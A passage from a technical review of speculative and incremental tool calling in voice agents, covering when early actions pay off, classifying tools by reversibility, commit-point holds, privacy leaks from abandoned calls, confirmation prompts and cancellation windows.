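More speech would not have helped this predictor much. In a separate test, its rules scored 37.5% on about half of each request and 39.4% on the whole request, so most of their errors came from crude text analysis. A language model scored 40.0% on the partial requests and 59.9% on the full ones, so its errors came partly from starting early. The developers kept the rules because the language model was unlikely to finish its prediction on a phone before the user stopped talking.

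### A game that rewards quick decisions

A game makes it easier to weigh speed against mistakes because both affect the score. In *So, which one is it?*, Paetzel, Manuvinakurike and DeVault (2015) built Eve, an agent that plays a picture game with a human partner. Both players have the same eight pictures. The human describes one, and Eve says "Got it!" once she is confident enough, or asks to skip the picture if it is taking too long. The pair earns two cents for each correct picture, and each round lasts 45 to 60 seconds.

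Eve's decisions depend on two numbers, the confidence she needs to choose a picture and the time after which she gives up. To set them, Paetzel and colleagues replayed recordings of human games and calculated what Eve would have scored with different combinations. For each set of pictures, they chose the combination that earned the most points per second. In one recording, a player describes a road sign with "uh okay a rock". If Eve needs a confidence of 0.3, she chooses the right picture at 2.72 seconds. Saying "Got it!" takes another 0.5 seconds and the partner's click 0.25, so the point takes 3.47 seconds in total.

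They did this for three versions of Eve. The fully incremental version reconsiders its choice every 100 milliseconds while the partner is talking. The partly incremental version transcribes during the speech but decides only when the partner pauses. The non-incremental version does both afterwards. In the live test, 25 people played with each version, and 25 pairs of people played with each other.

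| Matcher | Confidence needed (pets) | Gives up after (pets) | Mean bonus per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully incremental | 0.70 | 8 s | $0.33 |
| Partly incremental | 0.52 | 8 s | $0.25 |
| Non-incremental | 0.89 | 2 s | $0.23 |
| Human | – | – | $0.36 |

The fully incremental version earned significantly more than the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. Faster transcription alone was therefore not enough, and the gain came from deciding during the speech. The fully incremental version did not differ significantly from the human pairs, though a test with 25 games each could easily miss a small difference. Players also felt that this version of Eve understood them better, even though all three used the same language-understanding component.

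The best thresholds depended on how the agent processed speech. The fully incremental version can listen for another tenth of a second and reconsider, so it loses little time by waiting. The other versions have to wait for a pause once a partner starts talking, however unhelpful the description is. For pictures of bicycles, the non-incremental version did best by skipping immediately. A confidence threshold that works well for one agent may therefore be wrong for another, or for the same agent after its recogniser changes.

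Such a policy can also be learned by trial and error instead of set by tuning two numbers. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Model Incrementality in a Fast-Paced Dialogue Game* (Manuvinakurike, DeVault and Georgila, 2017) reports that a policy learned this way did better in simulations than a strong earlier policy for a game of this kind. But the penalty for a mistake in the picture game is only a point and a few seconds, so the results apply best to agents whose mistakes are similarly minor.

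### Training a model to find the actionable point

Peng and colleagues trained a model directly on examples of the earliest point at which an agent could act. No collection of recorded speech has this point marked, so they generated 786 hours of artificial dialogue. Language models wrote the conversations, a synthesiser turned them into speech, and an alignment program recorded when each word occurred.

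Another language model proposed tool calls and labeled each with the time when it became possible. Automatic checks then removed calls that could not run. If a call used an argument that the user hadn't yet given or would later change, the checks corrected the argument or moved the label to a later time. Of 140,595 proposed calls, 53,492 remained. Some labels may be too late, because the checks never moved a label earlier.

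These labels use hindsight. In the flight example, the label would belong at "June third", because the labeller knows that the user will drop Rome. But the speech up to 2.3 seconds would be the same from someone who really wanted to go to Rome, so even a perfect model would sometimes call a tool before the labelled point.

The model puts itself in one of four states after every 0.6 seconds of speech:

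- WAIT means that it has not heard enough.
- UNSURE means that it has recognised a likely tool but lacks some details.
- READY means that it knows the tool and all the required arguments.
- HOLD means that it has already responded to these words and should not do so again.

At READY, the listening model passes its transcript to a separate language model, which writes the call. When the timing was right, the call was exactly correct in 54% of cases, compared with 17% when the listening model wrote it itself.

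Correct calls went out an average of 1.8 to 2.0 seconds before the end of the turn, but these lead times were very unevenly distributed. The table compares a model trained only to transcribe with one also trained to write calls. The separate language model wrote the calls for both models.

| Savings among correct calls | Trained to transcribe | Also trained to write calls |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.83 s | 2.01 s |
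| Median | 0.0 s | 0.7 s |
| Sent before the turn ended | 50% | 54% |
| Saved more than one second | 44% | 47% |

About half of the correct calls saved no time, and a minority saved several seconds. The calls that went out early saved a median of 2.6 seconds. These figures count from the end of the user's turn, so an agent that would otherwise wait for 0.75 seconds of silence saves that time as well.

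The labels limit how much time can be saved. Perfect timing would have saved a median of 1.36 seconds on the artificial dialogues. On spoken versions of the customer-service tasks in τ²-bench, the median saving would have been zero, because the callers tend to give the decisive detail last. Correct calls there had a mean lead of 1.1 seconds.

These savings also exclude calls that were wrong or never made. The model responded at about the right time to half of the labelled points, a little over half of the resulting calls were exactly right, and about half of those correct calls went out early. Multiplying these rates suggests that only about one labelled call in seven was both correct and early, but this estimate is rough because the rates come from slightly different sets of calls.

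A missed opportunity does little harm if the agent can still make an ordinary call after the endpoint, because the user then waits only as long as before. Needless calls are harder to justify. They made up 59% of the early calls, but also about two-thirds of the calls by the system that waited for each turn to end, so starting early can't be the only cause.

### When an early call is worth the risk

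Whether a 59% error rate is acceptable depends on the consequences of a wrong call and the time a correct one saves. Suppose a tool takes D seconds and the agent launches it L seconds before the endpoint. A call that waits for the endpoint finishes D seconds after it, while the early call finishes D − L seconds after it, or before it if L is larger than D. The early call therefore shortens the wait after the endpoint by T = min(L, D) seconds. A lookup that takes 0.2 seconds saves at most 0.2 seconds, however early it starts.

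Let V be the value of one second to the user, q the probability that the early call is wrong, and C the cost of a wrong call. A correct call costs nothing extra, because the agent would have made it anyway. Launching early then pays if the expected gain exceeds the expected loss:

(1 − q) × V × T > q × C

Solving for q gives the highest acceptable probability of a wrong call:

q < VT / (VT + C)

In *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows*, Fareed (2026) uses the same comparison for chains of language-model and tool calls. In Fareed's examples, a second is worth 1.7 cents for a user who would pay a dollar to save a minute, and 2.8 cents for an analyst who earns $100 an hour. The costs below are invented, with a second worth 2 cents.

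| | Flight search | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved by a correct early call | 2 s | 2 s |
| Value of that time | 4 cents | 4 cents |
| Cost of a wrong call | 1 cent | $20 |
| Highest acceptable chance of a wrong call | 80% | 0.2% |
| Expected result if 5% of calls are wrong | Gain of 3.75 cents | Loss of 96 cents |
| Expected result if 59% of calls are wrong | Gain of 1.05 cents | Loss of $11.78 |

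With these figures, the search is worth launching early even if it is wrong more often than right, but the payment is worth launching early only if it is wrong less than once in 500 times. To be 95% confident of such a low rate, a developer would need about 1,500 early payments without an error. Fareed doesn't apply the rule to card charges, because repeating the call with the right details does not undo the first charge.

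The result for the search depends on which costs are counted. If one wrong search in 20 leads the agent to give an outdated answer, and that answer causes the user 50 cents' worth of trouble, the average cost of a wrong search rises from 1 cent to 3.5 cents. The acceptable error rate then drops from 80% to 53%, so the 59% error rate is too high. An agent that can stop a wrong call in time has a lower cost and can accept more errors.

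The probability should also include only errors that waiting would have prevented, so using the whole 59% would overstate the risk of starting early.

Developers can estimate q for each tool from their own logs. Fareed starts with a guess based on the kind of step and updates it with each success or failure. For example, a developer might start with a 50% success rate and give that guess the weight of two past calls. If eight of the next ten early calls are right, the estimate becomes (1 + 8) / (2 + 10) = 75%, so q is 25%. Using logs also makes developers less dependent on a model's own confidence, which Zhou and colleagues found to be slightly too high.

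Predicting a call takes time and computing power even when the agent decides not to launch it. *SPORK* (2026), which predicts an agent's next tool call while the language model is still writing, spreads this overhead over every turn that involves a tool. If the system saves one second on 40% of such turns, the overhead must stay below 0.4 seconds per turn to save time overall. *TomasuLLM* (2026), which runs predicted calls in isolation until it has checked them, found that starting a read early rarely saved more time than the preparation took if the read lasted less than a second.

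An agent can also wait briefly before starting a search, sometimes without delaying its response. In the flight example, a two-second search will finish by the endpoint at 6.0 seconds if it starts by 4.0 seconds. An agent that delayed its search for Rome from 2.3 to 3.1 seconds would have heard "no, wait" without losing any time.

But the agent doesn't know at 2.3 seconds that the user will keep talking. If the request ends there, waiting until 3.1 seconds delays the answer by 0.8 seconds, which costs 1.6 cents. By the same rule, the agent should launch the 1-cent search immediately unless the chance of a correction is above 1.6 / (1.6 + 1) = 62%. For the payment, the limit is 0.08%.

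## Choosing which actions may run early and which must wait

An early flight search can be worth the risk while an early payment is not, mostly because the two calls have different effects outside the agent. Designers can make many of these decisions in advance by sorting tools by these effects, so that the agent doesn't have to assess the risk of every call while the user is talking.

| Kind of action | Example | If the user then changes the request | Run it early? |
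|---|---|---|---|
| Private computation | Working out the date of "next Friday" | The agent drops the result | Yes |
| Read-only call | Searching an airline's flights to Rome | The agent drops the result, but the airline has received the search | Usually |
| Cancellable change | Holding a seat for 15 minutes without payment | The agent has to release the seat | Only if cancelling is cheap and reliable |
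| Irreversible change | Paying for a non-refundable ticket | The money is gone | No |

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses a similar scheme but divides the cancellable changes into two kinds. Some can be reversed exactly, as when the agent deletes a file it created. The agent can only compensate for others, for example by cancelling a ticket for a fee or sending a correction after an email. If the user's new request conflicts with an action the agent has already taken, a read leaves nothing to undo and an exact reversal usually takes little work. Compensation always involves some loss, and after an irreversible action the agent can no longer fully satisfy the new request. A better model cannot reduce this work or loss once the action has run, so Zhai and colleagues suggest changing the tools, for example by adding a way to cancel.

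A tool's name doesn't always determine what kind of action it performs. Buying a ticket with free cancellation for 24 hours is a cancellable change during that period but irreversible after that.

An action can also be unsafe to run early even if it is *idempotent*, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *SPECMEM* that deleting the wrong file is a loss, even though deleting it twice is no worse than deleting it once. Fareed allows an idempotent write to run early if the corrected call will overwrite it. That works if the user changes an alarm from seven to eight o'clock and both calls set the same alarm, but not if the user changes whose phone number to update, because the second call leaves the first person's record wrong.

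One might still let an irreversible action run early when the agent is very confident. Song and colleagues simulated this with an agent that guesses the next tool call from the user's earlier ones. Each run had 400 calls, 45% of them to tools with irreversible effects.

| Rule for irreversible actions | Wrong irreversible actions per run |
|---|---|
| Run every guess | 124 |
| Run a guess only if the new request is similar enough to the earlier one | 40 |
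| Always wait until the model has confirmed the call | 0 |

The zero follows from the rule itself, so the delays it caused are more informative. About 41 correct irreversible actions per run had to wait, while about 214 safe calls still ran early. The simulation made wrong guesses very common, but confidence scores also failed to screen out many wrong guesses when Song and colleagues replayed requests from a tool-calling benchmark. Some wrong guesses had a similarity score of 0.9995 out of 1, and a threshold of 0.9 still let through 33% to 60% of them. Similarly, in the flight example, the agent can be certain that it heard "Rome" and still be about to book the wrong city.

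### What a wrong search costs

When an agent runs a wrong read early, discarding the result leaves the agent's records and the database as they were, but the company that runs the database has still received the query. Many designs for early tool use nevertheless treat reads as having no lasting effect. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026), for example, states that a wrong read "costs no more than being discarded".

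Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Tool Calls*, studied what such abandoned calls disclose. In their example, a user asks about the penalty for ending a lease early. The agent searches for tenancy law, which it needs, but also looks up vacant apartments, eviction law and personal loan rates in case they are useful, and never uses those results. The companies that received the searches could infer that the user might be facing eviction and short of money, though the user mentioned neither.

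To measure the leak, they showed a language model the calls an outside company would see and asked it to pick the sensitive topic behind them from a list. On 30 hand-written tasks with a fixed plan, the model succeeded 44% of the time when the agent made only the calls it needed, and 97% when the agent also made early ones. Allowing only read-only calls to run early, as Hooper and colleagues do, left the figure at 97%. In a separate test on 30 tasks about health, employment and finance, the success rates were 7% without early calls, 26% with them, and 23% with the read-only rule.

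These agents guessed what the user might want next, and abandoned more than 80% of their early calls. A voice agent that searches only for what the user has said discloses less, but it can still disclose something the user then takes back. If someone says "Find me a divorce lawyer, no, sorry, a tax lawyer", an early search gives the provider both requests, and deleting the first result doesn't change what the provider knows.

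An agent can reduce this leak only before it sends the call. Mohammadi and colleagues tried replacing sensitive search terms with general ones, searching a local substitute instead of the outside service, and delaying calls the agent was unsure it would need. On the health, employment and finance tasks, these methods cut the figure to between 0% and 4%, with no clear loss in answer quality. The local substitute was the most private, but the quality of its results depends on the local data.

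Wrong reads also use up money and quotas. In the flight example with two corrections, an agent that searches whenever the request looks complete makes three searches instead of one. If the airline's service allows 60 searches a minute, the agent can handle 60 such users a minute by waiting but only 20 by starting early. If searches are paid, the cost per user also triples. *Optimizing Agentic Language Model Inference via Speculative Tool Calls* (2025) therefore limits early calls to tools that are cheap and have no side effects.

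Some read-only calls leave a record that matters. A lender's formal credit check only reads a credit file, but it can leave an entry that other lenders see. Letting read-only calls run early is a good default, with exceptions for calls that are sensitive, expensive, limited in number or recorded.

### Speculative Interaction Agents

In May 2026, Hooper and colleagues published the most complete design for running reads early and holding back changes. Their software passes the user's words to a language model a few at a time and marks each update as partial or final. After each update, the model reasons briefly, then calls a tool, waits for more information, or gives its final answer. If new words or a tool result arrive while the model is writing, the software interrupts the model and inserts them. The software rejects any final answer given before the request is complete.

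The model can replace or remove a tool call by giving its number. A separate program, the task manager, decides when each call runs. For example, a user might say, "Find me a flight to Rome on June first, no, wait, to Milan, and text Anna when it lands."

| Latest words | What the model writes | What the task manager does |
|---|---|---|
| "Find me a flight to Rome on June first" | Call 1: search for flights to Rome. Call 2: check the seats on the best flight from call 1 | Starts call 1 and keeps call 2 until the result arrives |
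| "no, wait, to Milan" | A new call 1: search for flights to Milan. An instruction to remove call 2 | Discards the search for Rome, drops call 2 and starts the search for Milan |
| "and text Anna when it lands" | Call 3: find Anna's number. Call 4: text her the arrival time from call 1 | Starts call 3 and holds call 4 |
| (end of the request) | A pause | Sends the text once calls 1 and 3 have returned |

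Removing a call also cancels any call that depended on its result. If a search has finished but its result has not yet reached the model, the task manager discards the result and notifies the model that it will not arrive.

Call 4 has to wait because sending a text changes something outside the agent. The task manager releases such calls at the *commit point*, which requires two conditions:

1. The final part of the user's request has arrived.
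2. The model has then either paused or written a call with a higher number than any before it.

The second condition is meant to show that the model has finished correcting its earlier calls. A pause is fairly good evidence of that, but a higher number is weaker evidence because the model might add a new call before fixing an old one. If the user's last words were "actually, text Ben, and set a reminder", a model that wrote the reminder first would release the text to Anna.

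Hooper and colleagues borrowed the hold from computer processors. Often a processor's next instruction depends on a result it doesn't have yet, so it guesses and carries on. Meanwhile it may read from memory, but it holds its writes in a buffer. If the guess was right, the processor commits the instructions and the writes go through. If not, it empties the buffer and memory stays as it was.

At the commit point, a processor can determine for certain whether its prediction was correct, but an agent has only an estimate that the user has finished, and the user can still change their mind later. Even reads may be risky to run early. As Mohammadi and colleagues note, the Spectre attacks exploited traces left by work that the processor later discarded.

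### How well the design works

In the earlier test with OpenAI's voice interface, the design was 1.3 times as fast on search questions and 1.7 times as fast on assistant tasks, with little loss of accuracy. Only the assistant tasks include tools that change anything, so only they test the effect of delaying changes. The speedup was still larger on those tasks, perhaps because the model could choose and prepare the changes while the user was talking.

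Llama-3.2-3B, like Qwen2.5-3B, needed training on requests that arrive in pieces. This training raised its score as a speculative agent on the assistant tasks from 10.8% to 65.2%. A version that waited for the whole request scored 66.8% but took 5.0 seconds, compared with 2.5 seconds for the trained speculative agent. In a tenth of the training examples, the model had to change or remove a wrong early call.

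These scores come from tidy written requests. Hooper and colleagues also recorded 24 project contributors speaking their own requests to a voice assistant, some of which included changes of mind. They kept 177 of the 278 recordings and left hesitations, repetitions and recognition errors in the transcripts. The comparison below is between ordinary models that wait for the whole request and models specially trained to start early.

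| Model | Accuracy, waits | Accuracy, starts early | Delay, waits | Delay, starts early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.0% | 13.6% | 9.3 s | 14.3 s |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 19.2% | 15.3% | 5.6 s | 9.3 s |

On natural speech, starting early made both models slower and less accurate. Hooper and colleagues attribute the delay to the models repeating actions. The accuracy figures correspond to 39 correct requests for Qwen when it waited and 24 when it started early, and to 34 and 27 for Llama. Llama's difference of seven requests may be due to chance, and the delays are averages over only ten samples. Both models did badly even when they waited, so the requests were hard for reasons other than early action.

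The reference answers may also have affected the scores. The instructions for correcting these answers required every initial tool call to stay in the plan, even when the user had changed their mind. If the evaluation ran those plans to obtain the target state, an agent could have lost points for rightly not sending a message the user had decided against.

Hooper and colleagues report results on natural speech only for the two small models, so a large commercial model might do much better. Still, the speed gains on tidy text are weak evidence of how well the method would work on requests that contain corrections, which the hold is supposed to make safe.

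### Tools with missing or wrong labels

The task manager delays sending a text because somebody labelled that tool by hand as one that must wait. Labelling by hand is manageable for a laptop assistant with a fixed set of tools. An agent that connects to other companies' tools has to rely on labels from those companies, and many don't supply any.

Agents often reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets developers label a tool as read-only, destructive or idempotent. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined 2,766 tools on 195 randomly chosen servers and found that 58.8% had no such labels. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) found at least one label on 74% of 98,291 tools. But one publisher supplied 45% of those tools, all fully labelled, and 47% of the rest had no labels. The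 standard doesn't enforce the labels, and none of them specifies how to cancel an action.

Labels can also be wrong. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, found destructive tools labelled as read-only or non-destructive. Even a correct "non-destructive" label is not enough to let a tool run early, because the agent needs to know that the tool is read-only. Adding a calendar entry, for example, destroys nothing, but it changes the calendar and may send invitations.

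Developers could have language models fill in the missing labels. In the same study, two models from different companies labeled 366 tools as destructive or not, based on their code, and the labels matched for 89% of the tools. Two people then checked a sample and disagreed with the models' label on five of the 56 tools they were sure about. In all five cases, the models had labeled a harmless tool destructive. This is the safer error, because a harmless tool that waits for the commit point is delayed by only a second or two. Simpler methods do worse. The rule-based program that Mohammadi and colleagues used to sort calls by their effects scored only 0.45 out of 1 against a strong model's labels.

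It makes sense to hold back any tool without a trustworthy label. *TomasuLLM*, which also borrows from processor design, does not run a tool early if it cannot observe the tool's effects. *AOSpec* (2026) is less strict and lets some state-changing tools run early inside a sandbox, an isolated copy of the files and programs that the system can discard. A sandbox works for editing a document, but not for sending a payment or a text message, which has to leave the sandbox to have any effect.

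### When the hold ends too soon

Correct labels don't help if the agent reaches the commit point while the user is still talking. In Hooper and colleagues' tests, the simulation marked the last part of each request as final, so the agent never had to detect the end. A real agent depends on its endpoint detector for this. If the detector mistakes the pause after "Cancel my order" for the end of the request, the model has nothing to correct and pauses too. That meets both conditions, so the agent runs the cancellation.

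The agent can use different endpoints for different actions. Xu and colleagues note that a system may keep waiting after the endpoint before it commits, for instance to determine who was speaking or whether that person is allowed to make the request. It could answer a question after a short silence but wait longer before changing anything.

Raux and Eskenazi's cost comparison gives an idea of how much longer to wait. In the earlier example, with even odds that the user had finished, the system waited about 870 milliseconds. If acting too soon is ten times as harmful as in that example, the formula gives a wait of about 1.7 seconds, and if it is a hundred times as harmful, about 2.6 seconds. Each tenfold increase in harm adds less than a second. That seems a reasonable delay before a payment, especially if the agent has already started to answer. However, the formula assumes that long pauses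 are rare, which is not true for many people who stutter.

### Running the harmless part first

Many requests combine harmless steps with risky ones, so the agent can start the harmless steps while the rest wait. Constantin, Niehues and Waibel (2019), in *Incremental processing of noisy user utterances in the spoken language understanding task*, give the example of a household robot. The user begins with "Bring me from the kitchen" and then describes a favourite cup at length. The robot can walk to the kitchen after the first five words and learn on the way what to fetch.

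Database searches can work the same way. In another of their examples, the user wants to fly from Kansas City to Chicago next Wednesday and arrive around 7 p.m. The system can first look up all the flights for that day, since the results will be useful whatever arrival time the user names, and then filter them once it hears the time.

The robot was only an illustration, and the experiments instead tested whether a model can extract the details of a flight request from its beginning. The researchers turned each training request of n words into n requests, containing the first word, the first two words, and so on, and paired each with the details available at that point. For "I want a flight from New York to San", the correct output includes the unfinished destination "San", which already narrows the search to places such as San Diego and San Francisco. Training this way improved the F1 score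 by up to 47.91 percentage points.

A booking can be split further if the airline's system allows it:

1. Search for flights, which is read-only.
2. Ask for an exact price, which is also read-only.
3. Hold a seat for a limited time, which the agent can cancel.
4. Pay.

The agent could take the first two steps while the user is speaking, and perhaps the third. Trofimov and Novikov show why the price matters with the example of a trip on a budget of 1,500 euros. To save time, an agent books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel in parallel. Both bookings succeed, but together they exceed the budget, and the agent can cancel only the hotel. If it had asked for both prices first, it would have found the problem before buying anything.

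A temporary hold is riskier than a price request because other people may act on it. In another of their examples, an agent reserves a room, sends invitations that name it, and then releases the room. The reservation is easy to cancel, but the invitations are now wrong. Anything that depends on a provisional booking therefore has to wait as well.

Splitting an action so that a harmless first part can run early requires deciding what counts as harmless. If a robot sets off to fetch a cup and the user says "from the kitchen, no, the bedroom", the robot has broken nothing, but it may now be further from the cup than when it started. Xu and colleagues describe a robot called MIRA that plans its movements well ahead but releases only a short stretch at a time, which it can still cancel. Some actions have no harmless first part. An agent negotiating a price, for instance, can learn how the seller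 reacts only by making an offer.

### Asking the user first

The agent can ask the user to confirm actions that remain irreversible. With *explicit confirmation*, the user must answer a question before the agent proceeds, such as "That's 240 euros for a flight to Milan on June third. Shall I book it?" With *implicit confirmation*, the agent mentions what it understood and carries on unless the user objects. Nuance's *Requesting confirmation*, a guide for designers of voice systems, recommends explicit confirmation before a payment or any action that the system cannot undo. It warns that with implicit confirmation, users may miss the error or be unsure how to correct it. *Analysis of user behavior under error conditions in spoken dialogs* supports this with data from real conversations. Users who discovered an error through implicit confirmation were less likely to get the conversation back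 on track than those who learned of it in other ways, and took longer to do so.

A question also gives users another chance to finish a request that the agent has cut short, but users still miss many errors. Hong and Findlater (2018), in *Identifying speech input errors through audio-only interaction*, studied which recognition errors people miss when they hear the recognised text read aloud. According to *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* (2024), participants missed about half of the errors when the voice read 200 words a minute. The rate may be lower for bookings, because a short question with one city and one date should be easier to check than a dictated message. However, errors involving short or similar-sounding words are especially hard to catch, and recognisers make such errors, for example "fourteen" for "forty".

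People who check an agent's work on a screen miss errors too. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants worked on programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made errors without any visible sign. When participants missed these errors, they were often highly confident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that spelled out the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident with it, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

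A question can still be worth asking if the user catches only half of the errors. Let q be the probability that the action is wrong for any reason, k the share of errors the user catches, C the cost of a wrong action, V the value of a second, and t the time that the question and answer take. Asking pays if

q × k × C > V × t

Suppose a second is worth 2 cents, as before, and asking for confirmation takes four seconds, so it costs 8 cents. If a wrong payment costs $20 and users catch half of the errors when asked, asking is worthwhile when more than 0.8% of payments would be wrong. Asking is never worthwhile for a flight search that costs 1 cent when wrong. If 2% of payments would be wrong, asking reduces the number of wrong payments from 20 in 1,000 to 10. Those ten still cost $200, so the agent should hold the payment and try to understand the request correctly before it asks.

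The calculation assumes that k stays the same however often the agent asks, which is unlikely. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents that work on users' files. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of them, and some users had switched it on to avoid hundreds of questions per session. In 31 reports, some of them among those 80, the question didn't make clear what the user was approving, often because it showed a command instead of its effect. A spoken "Shall I go ahead?" has the same defect, because the user can't tell from it whether the agent has the right city.

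The same trade-off limits how well confirmation prompts can substitute for good labels. Yao and colleagues paired destructive tools with 25 open-source applications and found that in 60.7% of the combinations, the tool would run without anyone's approval by default. If the applications asked about every tool that wasn't labelled safe, this would fall to 5.4%. But for harmless tools that looked destructive, the share of combinations that prompt the user would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. Making unlabelled tools wait for the commit point annoys users much less than asking about them, so an agent can be stricter about what runs early than about what needs approval.

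When the agent asks for confirmation also matters. Sagawa, Mitamura and Nyberg (2004) found in *A comparison of confirmation styles for error handling* that users preferred a single confirmation at the end when the system had understood everything, but explicit confirmation when it had made an error. Which case applies isn't known in advance. For tasks with many steps, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports that seven of eight participants disliked checking only at the end, because they then had to search every step for the mistake and redo the work. An agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car should probably ask for confirmation before each purchase, but not for the searches in between.

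The user's answer to a confirmation question is also speech, so the agent can act on it too early. If the user says "yes", pauses, and adds "but on the fourth", an agent that pays at "yes" has bought a ticket for the wrong day with the user's apparent approval.

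## Cancelling or replacing an action already under way

When a user says "to Rome on June first, no, wait, to Milan", the agent may already have started an action for Rome. It can respond in four ways, each with different lasting effects.

| Operation | In the flight example | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke the hypothesis | The agent drops "destination: Rome" from its own records | Any call it has already sent, which keeps running |
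| Cancel the call | The agent asks the airline's system to stop | A record of the request, and often doubt about whether the call stopped in time |
| Replace the arguments | The call continues with Milan in place of Rome | Earlier work, some of which may have depended on Rome |
| Compensate | The agent cancels a finished booking | Both transactions, and perhaps a fee and two emails |

Zhai and colleagues separate what an agent knows from what it has changed in the world. Software can always restore the agent's earlier knowledge by cutting text from the model's input, but it can undo the agent's changes to the world only if the tools allow it. An agent that revokes "Rome" but does nothing about the call can end up with a booking that appears nowhere in its plans.

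An agent can also leave out the result of an unwanted task without stopping the task. In *Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user made five requests and withdrew one while the tools were running. GPT Live 1.0 left out the result of the withdrawn request in 40% of 20 cases, and four other commercial voice agents did so in 85% to 95%. The benchmark scores what the agent announces, so the tool may have run to the end even when the agent left out its result.

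A user who says "stop" may want to end the conversation, mute notifications or cancel the work, and the voice assistant *Richard* (2026) has a separate control for each. If the user revises a task that is already running, the assistant records the change, finishes the current attempt with the old version, and asks for confirmation before it runs the new one. This avoids confusing a recorded change with an applied one, but an agent that was about to book a flight would book the original one before applying the change.

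### Replacing an action after a revision

*Integrating Incremental Speech Recognition and POMDP-based Dialogue Systems* (Selfridge, Arizmendi and colleagues, 2012) describes an early design for replacing actions. The design lets a dialogue manager that can only handle complete turns work with partial transcripts. The software copies the dialogue manager, gives the copy a partial transcript, and checks what the copy would do next. If that action would advance the conversation, the system takes it at once. If the transcript then changes, the software makes a fresh copy of the original dialogue manager and tries again.

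In their example, a bus information system asks where the caller is leaving from, and the caller answers "Mckeesport Center":

| Partial transcript | What the copy would say | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| yew | – | Ignores the transcript as too unstable |
| ridge | "I'm sorry..." | Discards the copy |
| mckee | "Ok, Mckee..." | Starts this reply |
| mckeesport | "Ok, Mckeesport..." | Stops the first reply and starts this one |
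| mckeesport center | "Ok, Mckeesport..." | Continues |

The original dialogue manager stays unchanged until recognition is complete, so the wrong guess does not affect it. The caller may still have heard the start of "Mckee". Selfridge and colleagues warn that switching from one reply to another can be jarring, and suggest starting each reply with a short sound or silence, though this slightly delays the reply. They measured how accurately the system interpreted partial transcripts but did not test how callers react to replaced replies.

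Discarding the copy also discards its work. That hardly matters for a spoken reply, but a tool-using agent may have spent several seconds on searches that are still useful. Chowdhury (2026) studied how an agent can decide which earlier results to keep, patch or discard in *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision*. Suppose an agent has searched for hotels, filtered them by location, and then filtered them by rating. If the user adds "I'd rather be near the airport", the original search results are still valid, but the results of the location filter are not. The results of the rating filter are also outdated because they only include hotels in the wrong area, even though the user didn't mention ratings.

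A language model that judges each step separately can easily misjudge which steps a user's change affects. On a set of travel tasks, GPT-4o achieved only 44% of the possible savings this way. Chowdhury then asked the model once what kind of change the user had made, and used ordinary software to work out which steps it affected. This achieved 90% of the possible savings, even when the changes were worded indirectly. When every decision about what to reuse was correct, reusing valid results was 43% cheaper than starting again.

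The software can do this only if it has recorded which parts of the request each step used, much as the links in the incremental-unit model do. Chowdhury's method also assumes that the earlier steps have finished and changed nothing outside the agent, so it does not cover a booking that is still running.

### Launching on agreement, cancelling at the last moment

*RASSG*, published in October 2026 by Daijin Hu and Xi Wang, aims to prevent *stale execution*, in which an action becomes irreversible while its arguments do not match the user's final request. The agent can prevent this only during the *cancellation window*, the time after launch when it can still stop the action before it has any effect.

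The agent launches a call when three successive outputs of the speech recogniser give the same arguments. This resembles local agreement, but compares arguments instead of transcripts. In the experiments, a new output came every 0.96 seconds. With the timings from the earlier flight request, and ignoring computing time, the outputs at 2.88 and 3.84 seconds would both give Rome and June 1. If two matching outputs were enough, the agent would launch the call at 3.84 seconds, just before the user says "Milan". Since it needs three, it would not launch that call, because the next output gives Milan.

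But if the user had paused for a second before "no, wait", three outputs would have given Rome. The agent therefore keeps estimating p, the probability that the current call is wrong. A small neural network uses the recogniser's confidence, the text so far, earlier interpretations, pauses, and how long the current arguments have stayed the same to estimate the probabilities of four cases: the user is already correcting the arguments, they will change later, they are wrong and will stay wrong, or they are right. The sum of the first three probabilities is p.

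Suppose a booking takes four seconds and the agent can cancel it during the first three. A booking launched at 2.0 seconds becomes irreversible at 5.0. If new arguments arrive at 4.0 seconds and the agent swaps them into the running call, the booking still finishes at 6.0, whereas cancelling and starting again would finish at 8.0. Swapping the arguments works only if the first two seconds of work remain valid, for example because the system spent them checking the user's account.

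If no new arguments have arrived, the agent waits until its last chance to cancel. It makes a decision every 0.32 seconds and a cancellation takes 0.02 seconds to take effect, so in this example the last chance comes between 4.66 and 4.98 seconds. The agent waits because cancelling loses its progress, while switching to new arguments keeps it, and waiting gives the user as much time as possible to supply them.

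### When cancelling is worth it

At that last chance, the agent cancels if

C_stale × p > C_cancel + V × g × (1 − p)

C_stale is the cost of a stale execution, C_cancel the cost of cancelling, V the value of a second to the user, and g the seconds of work that cancelling would throw away. The left side is the expected cost of letting the call continue. The right side is the cost of cancelling, plus the expected cost of repeating work that was right all along. Solving for p gives the threshold:

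p > (C_cancel + Vg) / (C_stale + Vg)

The costs below are invented. A second is worth 2 cents, cancelling costs 1 cent, and the call has been running for two seconds.

| Cost of a stale execution | Calculation (in cents) | Cancel if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 5 / 9 | 56% |
| 20 cents | 5 / 24 | 21% |
| $1 | 5 / 104 | 4.8% |
| $20 | 5 / 2,004 | 0.25% |

With a 10% chance that the call is wrong, the agent would let the 20-cent action run and cancel the one-dollar action. The further an action has progressed, the higher that chance must be for the agent to cancel it. If the one-dollar action had been running for ten seconds, the agent would cancel it only if the chance of error were above 17.5%.

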